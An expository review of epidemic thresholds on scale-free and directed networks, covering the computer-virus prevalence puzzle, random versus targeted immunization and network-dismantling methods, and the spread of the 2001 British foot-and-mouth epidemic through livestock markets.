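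Tc = ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)

Tc is 0.2 in a network where every node has six links and 0.0145 in the network with ten hubs. The correction makes little difference if the second moment is large, and both thresholds are zero in an infinite scale-free network with γ of 3 or less.

In *Epidemic Thresholds on Scale-Free Graphs*, Blanchard, Chang and Krüger found the 2001 derivation intuitively convincing but mathematically doubtful, and sought to replace it. They built a random graph in which nodes choose partners by explicit rules, then deleted each link with the probability that the infection fails to cross it. Because such a graph contains almost no short loops, they could treat what remained as a branching process, in which every case produces an independent set of further cases. They again found no threshold when the second moment of the degree distribution was infinite. They also found that, in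 this case, a fixed share of all nodes lies within a bounded number of steps of one another, however large the graph becomes.

### How many nodes stay infected

A weak infection can remain rare even when the threshold is zero. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated the prevalence for the Barabási–Albert network, a standard model of network growth. Nodes join one at a time, and each attaches m links to existing nodes with a probability proportional to their degree. The resulting network is scale-free, with P(k) = 2m²/k³, γ = 3 and a mean degree of 2m.

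With this distribution the sum in the self-consistency condition becomes an integral that has an exact solution:

Θ = mλΘ × ln(1 + 1/(mλΘ))

Dividing both sides by Θ and solving for it gives

Θ = (1/(mλ)) × 1/(exp(1/(mλ)) − 1)

When λ is small, most infected nodes have few links, and for them ρk is close to λkΘ. Averaging over all nodes gives a prevalence of about λ⟨k⟩Θ, or 2mλΘ, which simplifies to

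ρ ≈ 2exp(−1/(mλ))

With m = 3, the prevalence is about 7 per cent at λ = 0.1, 0.25 per cent at λ = 0.05 and roughly one in nine million at λ = 0.02. As λ falls, the prevalence never reaches zero, but it soon becomes too small to matter in any network of ordinary size. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani thought this solved the virus puzzle, because viruses could persist at low prevalence over a range of spreading rates, without all of those rates being just above a threshold.

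Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated the SIS model on Barabási–Albert networks of 1,000 to 8.5 million nodes, with m = 3 and half the nodes infected at the start. As λ decreased, prevalence fell in proportion to exp(−C/λ), the form their theory predicts, and it hardly depended on network size. The theory also predicts that 1/C equals m, or 3, and the simulations gave 2.5. The researchers call this good agreement, but because C is in an exponent, the difference lowers the prevalence by a factor of almost four at λ = 0.05.

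### Thresholds in finite networks

May and Lloyd derived their outbreak sizes for an infinite population. A finite network has a finite second moment, so its threshold is above zero. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani addressed this in *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* (2002), within a year of their first paper. In *Thresholds for Epidemic Outbreaks in Finite Scale-Free Networks*, Hwang, Boccaletti and colleagues also always found a nonzero threshold in their simulations, though its practical importance depends on how small it is.

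The value for a Barabási–Albert network follows from a ranking of its nodes. The node with the i-th highest degree has about m√(N/i) links. Squaring this, adding up over all N nodes and dividing by N gives a second moment of about m² ln N. The mean degree is 2m, so

λc ≈ 2/(m ln N)

The threshold falls slowly as the network grows because it depends on the logarithm of the number of nodes. With m = 3, it is about 0.072 for ten thousand nodes, 0.048 for a million and 0.032 for a billion, so a thousandfold increase from a million nodes lowers it by only a third.

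It falls much faster when γ is 2.5. The second moment then grows with the square root of the cut-off, and the threshold is

λc ≈ 1/√(m × cut-off)

where m is again the smallest degree. The table compares networks with a mean degree of about 6. For γ = 2.5 this requires m = 2, and the cut-off is set at N to the power 2/3, following the rule for random power-law networks.

| Network | 10,000 nodes | 1 million nodes | 1 billion nodes |
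|---|---|---|---|
| Equal degrees | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Barabási–Albert (γ = 3, m = 3) | 0.072 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| Power law with γ = 2.5 (m = 2) | 0.033 | 0.0071 | 0.0007 |

The last entry assumes that a single node can have a million links. If no node could have more than 100, the threshold with γ = 2.5 would be about 0.071 whatever the size of the network. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani considered a gradual cut-off between 100 and 1,000 links and found a threshold close to a tenth of the equal-degree value. The threshold therefore vanishes only in an infinite network, but the equal-degree formula can be badly wrong for networks of realistic size.

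### Clustering and links between hubs

The formula λc = ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩ also assumes that nodes link at random. Eguíluz and Klemm, in *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks*, kept the degree distribution of the Barabási–Albert network but changed the wiring. In their model, only m nodes are active at any time. Each new node links to all of them and becomes active, and then one active node retires. Well-connected nodes are less likely to retire. A node that stays active long becomes a hub, and nearly all its neighbours have few links. The network is also highly clustered, meaning two neighbours of the same node are often linked to each other.

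In simulations with 100,000 nodes, Eguíluz and Klemm found a clear threshold. They proposed that an infection persists if λ times the average degree of the hubs' neighbours exceeds 1. In their network that average approaches ⟨k⟩ − 1, so

λc = 1/(⟨k⟩ − 1)

With a mean degree of 6, the threshold is 0.2, slightly higher than if all degrees were equal. It does not fall as the network grows, even though the second moment increases.

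They then tried a real network, the map of links between the Internet's autonomous systems, which are networks run by single operators such as Internet providers. For 1997, 1998 and 2000, ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩ gave thresholds of 0.012, 0.009 and 0.007, but the thresholds in the simulations were at least ten times higher. The average degree of the neighbours of the two largest hubs gave a much better estimate. The simulations may have favoured a high threshold because a susceptible node with at least one infected neighbour caught the infection with probability λ, however many of its neighbours were infected. A hub surrounded by infected nodes was therefore no more likely to catch it again than a node with one infected neighbour.

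Boguñá, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani replied in *Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free networks with connectivity correlations* that a tendency of hubs to be linked to one another, or not to be, cannot restore the threshold by itself. They replaced the single Θ with a separate value for each degree, based on P(k′|k), the probability that a link from a node of degree k leads to one of degree k′. The threshold is then 1/Λ, where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries kP(k′|k). Λ measures how strongly repeated rounds of infection multiply the number of cases.

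Their proof uses the fact that every link has two ends, so there are as many links from nodes of degree k to nodes of degree k′ as in the other direction. It follows that

⟨k²⟩ = Σ kP(k) × (mean degree of the neighbours of nodes of degree k)

If the left side is infinite, the right side must be too. Even when hubs rarely link to each other, their links must end at other nodes, which then have neighbours of very high degree. Boguñá and colleagues show that this makes Λ infinite and the threshold zero, whether or not hubs tend to link to each other.

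The formulas give different thresholds for the star of 101 nodes from the friendship calculation. Eguíluz and Klemm's criterion gives 1, because all the hub's neighbours have one link, but it leaves out reinfection of the hub. The hub can infect 100 neighbours, and each of them can infect it again, so over two steps the infection multiplies by 100λ², which exceeds 1 when λ is above 0.1. The matrix has an eigenvalue of 10 and gives the same threshold. The formula without correlations gives 0.02, which is too low because it counts nonexistent links between hubs.

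This proof does not refute the simulations of the clustered network. Boguñá and colleagues assume that nodes differ only in degree and that there are no patterns beyond pairs of neighbours. They explicitly exclude networks in which nodes have a position and the paths between distant nodes are long, and they name Klemm and Eguíluz's network as an example. Their proof also concerns infinite networks, so the tenfold error on the Internet map does not contradict it. But the error means that the degree distribution alone was a poor guide to the threshold of the network that had inspired the theory. Later corrections to mean-field theory again changed the understanding of the threshold.

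### How well the theory fits the viruses

The case for the theory is strongest on prevalence. In a Barabási–Albert network of 100 million nodes with m = 3, a virus persists if λ is above 0.036, and it infects fewer than one computer in 1,000 if λ is below about 0.044. λ can therefore vary by about 20 per cent within this range, compared with 0.1 per cent if all nodes had equal degree. The range is wider still with the exponent reported for the Internet, γ = 2.5. Prevalence then falls only as the square of λ, not exponentially, but the threshold is so low that λ can vary almost fourfold. Viruses below the range would die out, which explains why nobody sees them for long. But the theory does not rule out viruses above the range, and these should have been common.

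The lifetimes fit less well. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated infections at λ = 0.065 and found the same pattern as in the data, an initial drop followed by an exponential decline. But their simulations on a network without hubs also produced an exponential decline when λ was below the ordinary threshold, so the pattern is not specific to scale-free networks. By the formula for finite networks, 0.065 is also below the threshold for the three smallest of their four test networks (6,250 to 25,000 nodes). They note that an infection in a larger network can survive so long that its lifetime is practically infinite. A persistent virus on an Internet of many millions of computers should therefore not have died out by chance within about 14 months. Either its spreading rate was close to the threshold, or something outside the model ended it.

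White and colleagues had already concluded that changes in machines and operating systems affected worldwide prevalence more than antivirus software did. Brain, one of the first PC viruses, spread when people started their computers from floppy disks, and it became rare once most machines started from a hard disk. In IBM's records, other viruses also rose and fell over several years instead of settling at a stable level, as the SIS model predicts they would.

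Slow growth is not conclusive evidence of hubs either. In simulations on Barabási–Albert networks, infections that started from one node grew more slowly than exponentially, which Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani thought matched the growth of real viruses. But the IBM models with localized software exchange produced slow, sometimes roughly linear growth without any hubs. The Barabási–Albert simulations also used spreading rates of 0.05 to 0.065 in networks of a million nodes, not far above the finite-size threshold of 0.048. At rates well above this threshold, the rate equations predict rapid exponential growth at first.

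The argument is weakest in its account of the network on which the viruses spread. All ten of the most common viruses in IBM's sample in 1994 and 1995 were boot viruses, which spread mainly by floppy disk, not over the Internet. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani suggested that people might exchange disks through a friendship network with properties similar to the Internet's. They reasoned that all three groups of viruses probably spread on similar networks because they showed the same statistical pattern. This assumes that a scale-free network causes the pattern, which is the claim at issue.

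In 2001 Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani wrote that their theory "could solve" the problem of low prevalence, and a year later they presented the problem as solved. Meanwhile, a study had found that e-mail exchange within one community of users was scale-free, with an exponent close to 2, which made the theory more plausible for e-mail worms. But they still had no measured spreading rate for any virus and no map of who exchanged disks with whom. Without these data, λ and m can be chosen to match almost any low prevalence.

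## Random against targeted immunization, 2000 to 2015

If a few hubs account for most of the second moment, protecting them should raise the epidemic threshold again. Research on network failures had already suggested that hubs were a weak point. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási studied how many nodes a network can lose before it breaks apart.

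### Random failures and the loss of hubs

Albert and colleagues compared a random network with a Barabási–Albert network, each with 10,000 nodes and a mean degree of 4. They removed nodes either at random, to simulate breakdowns, or in descending order of degree, to simulate an informed attack.

When 5 per cent of the nodes failed at random, the average shortest path between two nodes in the scale-free network stayed the same. Removing the 5 per cent with the most links doubled it. The scale-free network broke into small pieces after losing the most-linked 18 per cent of its nodes, compared with 28 per cent for the random network. Two real networks broke up after smaller losses, a map of 6,209 autonomous systems on the Internet at about 3 per cent and a sample of 325,729 web pages at 6.7 per cent.

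The claim that scale-free networks are unusually good at surviving random failures is weaker. Albert and colleagues report that the random network also collapsed when 28 per cent of its nodes failed at random, which is hard to reconcile with theory. About three quarters of the nodes should have to fail before that network collapses, because a node reached by following a link leads on to four others on average. The same calculation gives nearly 90 per cent for the scale-free network. *Network Robustness Revisited* (2022) says that experts know several caveats to the famous result, but that these have received much less attention.

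Findings about breakdowns also apply to epidemics, because an immune node neither catches nor passes on the infection, so immunizing a node has the same effect as removing it. Immunizing enough nodes to break up the network stops any infection, however contagious. Often fewer are needed, since R0 only has to fall below 1.

### Three rules for choosing nodes

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani worked out how many nodes must be immune under three different rules. For random immunization, the critical share is again

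gc = 1 − λc/λ

The epidemic threshold λc is ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩, which is zero in an infinite scale-free network with γ of 3 or less because ⟨k²⟩ diverges. Random immunization therefore prevents an epidemic in such a network only if it reaches everyone.

Proportional immunization protects a larger share of the nodes with more links. An infected node of degree k transmits λk times while it is infectious, if all its neighbours are susceptible. Protecting a share 1 − 1/(λk) of the nodes of that degree offsets the advantage that their extra links give the infection. Nodes with fewer than 1/λ links need no protection. In the Barabási–Albert network, where P(k) = 2m²/k³, adding up over the other nodes gives

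gc = ∫ (1 − 1/(λk)) × 2m²/k³ dk = (mλ)² − ⅔(mλ)² = (mλ)²/3

with the integral running from 1/λ to infinity. The formula requires 1/λ to be at least m, the smallest degree.

Targeted immunization protects every node with more than K links. These nodes make up a share g = m²/K² of the network. The nodes still at risk contribute 2m² ln(K/m), or m² ln(1/g), to the second moment. Dividing by the mean degree, 2m, and multiplying by λ gives

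R0 = (mλ/2) × ln(1/g)

which falls to 1 when

gc ≈ exp(−2/(mλ))

The table applies the three formulas to a Barabási–Albert network of a million nodes with m = 3, for which λc is about 0.048.

| Rule | Critical share | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 − λc/λ | 52% | 81% |
| Proportional to degree | (mλ)²/3 | 3% | 19% |
| Highest degree first | exp(−2/(mλ)) | 0.13% | 7% |

Targeting has the largest advantage against weak infections. At λ = 0.1 it covers only nodes with more than about 84 links, but at λ = 0.25 the cut-off falls to 11 links. That is less than twice the mean degree, so most of the protected nodes are hardly hubs. The share of nodes that random immunization must cover grows with the size of the network, reaching 87 per cent for a billion nodes at λ = 0.25, while the other two shares stay the same.

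### What the simulations found

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated the SIS model with m = 3 and λ = 0.25. Under random immunization, the infection persisted in sufficiently large networks even when half the nodes were immune. Under targeted immunization, prevalence dropped sharply. Extending the end of the curve in a straight line gave a critical share of about 16 per cent, a fifth of the share for random immunization but more than twice the 7 per cent that the formula predicts.

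Simplification explains little of this gap. The short formula ignores that the remaining nodes lose links to immune neighbours unevenly, but solving Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's fuller equation, which includes this effect, gives about 8 per cent. The straight-line estimate probably doesn't explain the gap either, because the infection apparently persisted in simulations with 14 per cent of the nodes immune.

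The rest of the gap probably comes from mean-field theory itself, which does not account for pockets where the best-connected remaining nodes happen to be linked to one another. The error in R0 need not be large to explain this gap. With 16 per cent of the nodes immune, the fuller equation gives an R0 of 0.79, about a fifth below the value of 1 expected at the threshold. Because R0 depends on the logarithm of the immune share, making up that fifth requires immunizing twice as many nodes.

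On Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's rewired ring network, targeted immunization had no advantage over random immunization, which had required immunizing about 38.5 per cent of nodes. They took this as confirmation that targeting is useful only when degrees vary widely. But degrees in that network mostly range from 3 to 10, and by the same mean-field calculation, targeting should have required only 20 to 24 per cent. The theory therefore overstated the benefit of targeting on both networks.

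They also tested both methods on a map of the Internet with 6,313 nodes, a mean degree of 3.92 and γ of about 2.2. Randomly immunizing 25 per cent of the nodes cut prevalence by less than half. Targeted immunization of a very small share of the nodes eliminated the infection. This supports ranking targeted above random immunization on a real network, although the infection and its spreading rate were invented.

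### When some hubs are missed

A health service or network operator rarely knows every node's degree, so Dezső and Barabási (2002) asked in *Halting viruses in scale-free networks* whether a policy that finds hubs imperfectly can still restore a threshold. In their version of the SIS model, an infected node with k links recovers at a rate proportional to k^α. Treatment ignores degree when α is 0, and a larger α means the policy is better at finding hubs.

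A node of degree k now stays infectious for a time proportional to 1/k^α, so one factor of k^α drops out of the second moment. The threshold becomes

λc = ⟨k⟩/⟨k^(2−α)⟩ = αm^(α−1)

where the second form is for an infinite Barabási–Albert network. It is above zero for any positive α. With m = 3, it is 0.29 at α = 0.5 and 1 at α = 1. Simulations on 10,000 nodes agreed closely. Better targeting also required fewer cures in total, because fewer nodes were infected at any time.

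Part of this gain comes from extra treatment. At α = 0.5, even nodes with three links recover 1.7 times as fast as they would at α = 0. Measuring λ against the average recovery rate of all nodes removes this effect and gives a threshold of α(2 − α)/(2m). This threshold is highest at α = 1, where it equals 1/(2m), the threshold for equal degrees, so the best bias towards hubs within this family of policies exactly cancels the effect of unequal degrees.

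The result also assumes that a campaign is least likely to miss the largest hubs. If it instead misses one hub in ten regardless of degree, the epidemic threshold stays at zero in an infinite scale-free network with γ of 3 or less, because the degrees of the missed hubs still have an infinite second moment.

In the million-node example with λ = 0.25, a campaign that targets the top 7 per cent of nodes but misses a tenth of them leaves R0 at 1.42 instead of 1. To bring R0 down to 1, the campaign must target the top 24 per cent and protect nine tenths of them. If it misses one node in five, even targeting the whole network is not quite enough, because that protects 80 per cent of nodes and random immunization requires 81 per cent.

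The outcome is better if the campaign misses only smaller hubs. If it finds every node with more than 100 links but misses a tenth of the other targets, R0 is 1.16. Missing some targets also matters less in a network without extreme hubs. In the made-up network with ten hubs of 200 links each, protecting any eight of them stops an infection with λ = 0.05.

### Position in the core

A node's degree is its number of links, regardless of where they lead. Kitsak, Gallos and colleagues (2010), in *Identifying influential spreaders in complex networks*, proposed ranking nodes by how deep in the network they lie. Their method, k-shell decomposition, removes all nodes with one link, then any nodes this leaves with only one, and continues until every remaining node has at least two. The removed nodes form the first shell. Repeating the process with two links, then three, and so on gives every node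 a shell number. A hub attached mainly to nodes with no other links has a low shell number despite its high degree.

In simulated outbreaks on four real networks, the starting node's shell number predicted the size of the outbreak better than its degree did. The networks linked members of the LiveJournal website, e-mail users at a London university department, Swedish hospital patients, and actors in adult films. In the hospital network, two patients each had 96 links, but one was in shell 63 and the other in shell 26. Outbreaks that started from the first often spread widely, while those from the second mostly stayed nearby.

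This advantage depends on real networks having hubs on their periphery. When Kitsak and colleagues rewired the networks at random without changing any node's degree, the hubs all moved to the core and the two rankings agreed. The map of autonomous systems already had nearly this structure. Degree did better than shell number when an outbreak began at many nodes at once, because nodes in the deepest shells are close together and infect the same neighbours. *Spreaders in the Network SIR Model* (2012) confirms that shell number is useful but finds that eigenvector centrality, which gives a node a high score if its neighbours have high scores, generally does better.

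Radicchi and Castellano (2016), in *Fundamental difference between superblockers and superspreaders in networks*, found across a large set of real networks that the nodes whose removal best limits outbreaks were not the best starting points for them. Immunizing several neighbours in the same dense core can be wasteful, since an infection can still spread around them by many routes.

### Collective influence and eigenvalues

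Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, addressed the problem of choosing a set of nodes directly. They looked for the smallest set whose removal breaks the network into small pieces. Finding it exactly is impractical in a large network, so they developed a score called collective influence:

CI(i) = (k_i − 1) × Σ (k_j − 1)

The sum covers all nodes j exactly ℓ steps from node i, where ℓ is a chosen distance. The method removes the node with the highest score, updates the scores and repeats. If ℓ is 0, the method ranks nodes by degree.

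A node with few links can outrank a hub. With ℓ = 1, a node linked to four hubs with 50 links each scores 3 × 4 × 49, or 588. A hub linked to 20 nodes with two links each scores 19 × 20 × 1, or 380. Removing the first node cuts connections between large parts of the network, while removing the second mostly detaches small branches.

Morone and Makse tested collective influence on Twitter. When it had removed enough nodes to break up the network, removing as many nodes by the other rankings they could run at that scale, including degree, still left a connected piece of 30 to 70 per cent of the network. Those rankings had to remove about 50 per cent more nodes to break it up. Many Twitter hubs are linked to one another, so removing them all is partly redundant. Collective influence also required immunizing fewer people than the other rankings did on a network built from the phone calls of 14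 million people in Mexico. The method's derivation assumes few short loops, and Morone and Makse expect it to work on real networks only if loops are not too dense.

For an SIS infection, reducing the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix is closer to the actual goal than breaking up the network. This matrix has a 1 for every linked pair of nodes and a 0 for every other pair. The infection dies out quickly if λ is below 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. In *Models and Algorithms for Network Immunization*, Giakkoupis, Gionis and colleagues find the eigenvector for this eigenvalue, remove the node with the largest entry in it, and repeat. A large entry marks a node in the most tightly connected part of the network, where the infection builds up fastest.

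This lowered the eigenvalue more than removing nodes by degree on every network they tested. The advantage was substantial on a network of co-authors in database research and on a power grid, but small on the Internet map. Giakkoupis and colleagues attribute such differences to clustering, because their methods gained most on networks where a node's neighbours are often linked to one another. Removing nodes by degree is therefore a reasonable substitute on networks like the Internet, which inspired the original theory, but works less well on many social networks.

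### Recent comparisons

*NetBreaker* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 methods on 185 real networks of up to 1.69 million nodes. It measured the share of nodes each method had to remove before the largest connected piece held at most 10 per cent of the original network.

| Order of removal | Median share removed | Networks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 77% | 100% |
| k-shell position | 27% | 100% |
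| Degree, ranked once | 20% | 100% |
| Degree, updated after each removal | 16% | 100% |
| Collective influence | 14% | 95% |
| BPD | 11% | 98% |
| CoreHD | 11% | 100% |

CoreHD repeatedly strips away nodes with fewer than two links, then removes the highest-degree node from what is left. *Garbage in Garbage out* (2025) describes it as a degree-based way of destroying loops. BPD also targets loops, but it estimates each node's importance by passing probabilities along the links. Both have median running times below two seconds. The 12 machine-learning methods in the comparison did not consistently beat such techniques.

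Most of the benefit comes from choosing nodes by degree: the median share of nodes that must be removed falls from 77 to 20 per cent. Better rankings can nearly halve that share, but just updating the degrees after each removal achieves almost half of this further reduction. The differences among the best methods are small. In *Collective-Influence-Guided Feedback-Vertex-Set Selection for Network Dismantling* (2026), CoreHD and collective influence tie at 19.1 per cent on one type of artificial network, and the new variants tested do not beat them.

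These figures cannot be used directly as vaccination targets, because neither comparison simulates an infection. On the median network, CoreHD caused the largest single break after removing 9.6 per cent of the nodes, shortly before it reached the target, so a programme that ran out of resources at 8 per cent might achieve little.

### The cost of protecting hubs

Hubs have many links because they do useful work. Vaccinating or patching a hub can leave its links in use, whereas quarantining or disconnecting it cuts them. When Albert and colleagues removed the best-connected 2.5 per cent of the nodes on their Internet map, the average path length between the remaining nodes more than tripled. Breaking up the network is the goal in NetBreaker, but it would be disastrous for an operator who must keep the network running.

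Targeting also requires someone with the knowledge and authority to protect the chosen nodes. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani thought immunizing the Internet would require a global organization to secure selected routers or domains, and admitted it was hard to see how one could operate. Later methods find hubs without a map of the network, but someone still needs the authority to protect them.

In the million-node example, a vaccine that fails in one recipient in ten has the same effect on R0 as missing a tenth of the hubs. The share of nodes to vaccinate then rises from 7 to 24 per cent if the best-connected are vaccinated first, and from 81 to 90 per cent if nodes are chosen at random. Targeting still needs far fewer doses, but its advantage over random choice falls from about twelvefold to about fourfold.

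## Livestock markets and the British foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001

Livestock travel by lorry on known dates, mostly through markets, so a government can map the network through which their diseases spread far more completely than it can map a network of sexual contacts or exchanged floppy disks. Britain began to map its sheep trade only after the 2001 epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease, a highly infectious viral disease of cattle, sheep, pigs and goats. The virus had passed through several markets before anyone knew it was in the country.

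### Undetected spread through the markets

Defra's *Origin of the UK Foot and Mouth Disease epidemic in 2001* (2002), an inquiry by the government's chief veterinary officer, traced the epidemic to a pig farm in Northumberland that was licensed to feed its animals processed waste food. The pigs had probably caught the virus from contaminated meat by early February, but the farm was slow to report the disease. The wind then carried the virus to sheep on a nearby farm.

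On 13 February that farm sold 16 sheep at Hexham market. A dealer bought ten sheep, including some of these, and two days later sent them to Longtown market in Cumbria with 174 others from Hexham. At least 24,500 sheep entered Longtown between 14 and 23 February. Infected sheep leaving the market spread the virus directly to at least 71 premises, 20 of which belonged to dealers. One dealer's purchases brought the virus to Devon, which eventually had 173 infected premises. Buyers were unlikely to notice the disease, because its signs in sheep vary and often pass quickly.

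An official vet first suspected the disease on 19 February, in pigs at an abattoir in Essex, and a laboratory confirmed it the next day. The government banned livestock movements nationwide on 23 February. The National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002) reports that the virus had reached 48 premises before the first suspicion, 57 by confirmation and 119 by the time the ban began. The virus reached more than half of the 119 in the three days between confirmation and the ban.

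With the markets closed, the virus spread mainly between nearby farms, helped by shared workers and contaminated vehicles. The outbreaks formed 12 geographical clusters. New cases peaked at 50 a day on 30 March, and vets confirmed the last case on 30 September.

The National Audit Office reported in June 2002 that 2,026 premises had been infected, 893 of them in Cumbria. The government slaughtered about 4.2 million animals to control the disease, only about 1.3 million of them on infected premises. It also paid for the slaughter of 2.3 million healthy animals, mainly because farmers could not move them to market or to better conditions. These figures leave out many newborn lambs and calves.

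### A threshold for one-way links

When one farm sells sheep to another, the animals can carry infection to the buyer but not back to the seller. Each node therefore has two degrees, the number of incoming links, k_in, and the number of outgoing links, k_out. Every link that leaves one node arrives at another, so k_in and k_out have the same average, ⟨k⟩.

A random link now leads to a node with a probability proportional to its k_in, and the infection can leave along its k_out outgoing links. If P(k_in, k_out) is the share of nodes with a given pair of degrees, the average number of outgoing links at the node reached is

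Σ k_out × k_in P(k_in, k_out)/⟨k⟩ = ⟨k_in k_out⟩/⟨k⟩

This ratio replaces the ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ of two-way networks. There is no need to subtract one for the link by which the infection arrived, because that link does not lead out again. If T is the probability that infection crosses a link, then R0 = T⟨k_in k_out⟩/⟨k⟩, and the threshold is

Tc = ⟨k⟩/⟨k_in k_out⟩

The average product ⟨k_in k_out⟩ equals ⟨k⟩² plus the covariance of the two degrees, which measures how much they vary together. A node with many links therefore lowers the threshold only if it both receives and sends. The same holds for any one-way trade, such as the sale of nursery plants.

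Two example networks each have 1,000 premises, with an average of 3.98 links in and 3.98 out. In the first, ten markets have 200 links each way and the other 990 premises have two each way. The average product of links in and links out is (990 × 4 + 10 × 40,000)/1,000, or about 404, and dividing it by 3.98 gives a ratio of about 101. The second network replaces each market with two premises, one that collects animals and one that distributes them.

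| Unusual premises | ⟨k_in k_out⟩/⟨k⟩ | Threshold Tc |
|---|---|---|
| Ten markets with 200 links in and 200 out | 101 | 1% |
| Ten collectors (200 in, 2 out) and ten distributors (2 in, 200 out) | 3 | 33% |
| Ten collectors that send nothing and ten distributors that receive nothing | 1 | Almost 100% |

The first two versions have the same distribution of incoming links and the same distribution of outgoing links. They differ only in whether the premises with many incoming links also have many outgoing links, yet this changes the threshold by a factor of more than 30. In the third version, the other 980 premises have slightly more than two links each way, to keep the average at 3.98.

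Müller and Metz (2025), in *Epidemic threshold and localization of the SIS model on directed complex networks*, obtain a matching result for the SIS model by a more detailed method. When in-degree and out-degree are independent, the threshold in a very large network is 1/⟨k⟩ whatever the degree distribution, so hubs alone do not make the threshold vanish.

Infected abattoirs were the main source of several clusters in 2001, among them those in Anglesey and in Essex and Kent. Animals that enter an abattoir do not leave alive, but in the Essex cluster people and equipment carried the virus out. A network built only from animal movements leaves out such routes, so abattoirs appear in it as pure collectors.

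### The recorded network of sheep movements

Shirley and Rushton (2005), in *Where diseases and networks collide*, studied the network of transmission between infected premises during the first three weeks of the epidemic. They found that contacts were uneven both across the network as a whole and locally. They wrote that removing key premises would have worked better than the government's cull, but that this was no longer possible once the epidemic had begun.

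Records kept after the epidemic made it possible to look for key premises before another outbreak. Kiss, Green and Kao (2006), in *The network of sheep movements within Great Britain*, used data from January 2003 to November 2004. Markets had to move animals out within 48 hours and disinfect between sales, so Kiss and colleagues counted each trading day at a market as a separate node. In total, 131,927 nodes sent or received sheep, and 47,047 did so in the four busy weeks from 8 September 2004.

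Both degrees varied widely in that period, with distributions that looked roughly scale-free. They also tended to be high at the same nodes. In the best-connected part of the network, the correlation between k_in and k_out ranged from 0.57 to 0.98 over the periods studied, where 1 is a perfect correlation. These values are much closer to the first version of the example than to the second. Kiss and colleagues ranked the nodes of September 2004 by k_in × k_out, and 389 of the top 400 were market days. The others were seven showgrounds, three farms and one veterinary premises.

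They then removed nodes and measured the giant strong component, the largest group of nodes in which infection could get from any member to any other by following the direction of trade. It initially had 12,759 members. Random removal had little effect, but removing nodes in order of rank shrank it quickly, as on the Internet map. Here, though, the highest-ranked nodes were public markets, which are easy to find.

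The component's size indicates how large an outbreak could become if every link transmitted infection, but not how long that would take. In a four-week simulation, fewer nodes became infectious on the real network than on random networks with the same degrees. Markets traded with farms and not directly with each other, so an infection had to pass through poorly connected nodes to get from one market to another.

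### Regional trade and the farms that join markets

Kao, Danon and colleagues (2006), in *Demographic structure and pathogen dynamics on the network of livestock movements*, tested whether the one-way formula predicts large outbreaks. They treated every sheep movement in the four weeks from 19 May 2004 as infectious. The formula, which assumes that premises trade at random, gave an R0 of 13.3. A direct calculation from the full network, which accounts for who trades with whom, gave 14.1, so the assumption caused little error in R0.

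It caused a much larger error in the predicted size of an outbreak. Large outbreaks became possible only when R0 was about 4 or higher, rather than slightly above 1, and the exact value changed with the season. Most trade is regional, so an infection with a lower R0 keeps returning to the same group of premises. Large outbreaks require enough movements between these groups. Between June and September 2003, the number of movements rose about fourfold, while the giant strong component grew elevenfold.

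Two thirds of the movements in May and June 2004 went from farms to markets, and about a fifth went from markets to farms. Kao and colleagues suspected that farms that bought animals at one market and then sold at another connected the regions. To test this, they deleted a farm's movement to market if the previous animals to arrive on that farm had come from a different market. This removed 1,539 of the 24,589 links in the giant strong component, or about 6 per cent, and the component collapsed. Removing links at random had much less effect. An authority could therefore concentrate inspections on these few movements and leave the markets open, although no inspection could be guaranteed to stop all transmission through them, as deleting the links did in the test.

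The method also seems to work for cattle. *Impact of regulatory perturbations to disease spread through cattle movements* covers 2000 to 2009 and finds that the size of the giant strong component over ten days is a useful substitute for a full simulation of epidemic size. But both predictions come from movement records, so their agreement does not prove that a real epidemic would follow them.

### Standstills and records

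After the epidemic, the government required any premises that received livestock to wait 20 days before sending animals elsewhere, with a few exceptions. Scotland shortened this standstill to 13 days for sheep and cattle in February 2002, and England and Wales shortened it to six days in March 2003. The government also banned the feeding of swill and direct trade between markets. Computerized records had existed for cattle since 1998, and *Sheep Movement Networks and the Transmission of Infectious Diseases* dates those for sheep to 2002.

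A standstill slows the movement of animals from one market to a farm or dealer and on to the next market. It does not reduce the number of links at a market, because animals still arrive and leave within a day or two. The sheep sold at Hexham on 13 February 2001 were at Longtown on 15 February. A six-day standstill would have kept them on the dealer's premises until about 19 February, the day a vet first suspected the disease. But the movement ban came only on 23 February, so they could still have reached Longtown while it was open. A 20-day standstill would have held them until March.

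Delay also gives farmers time to notice illness. Kao and colleagues expected this to help in cattle and pigs, where many animals in an infected herd would show signs within six to 13 days. It helps less in sheep, the species that carried the virus across the country in 2001.

*Contact Structure and the Spread of Disease on Livestock Networks*, which compared movements in February and September 2003, concluded that the six-day standstill had reduced the part sheep could play in an epidemic, but that they could still play a major part if the virus arrived in early autumn. Kao and colleagues simulated an early-autumn arrival by infecting ten sheep farms in Northumberland in September 2004 and replaying the recorded movements for three weeks, with local spread added. The simulated outbreaks were similar in size and geographical extent to the 2001 epidemic before the movement ban, even though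 the new standstills were in force.

Nobody can measure how much the rules changed the sheep network, because no comparable record of the trade exists from before 2001. The low risk that Kao and colleagues found in winter is encouraging, since the 2001 epidemic began in February. This finding is consistent with the rules having worked, but other changes in the sheep trade could have contributed.

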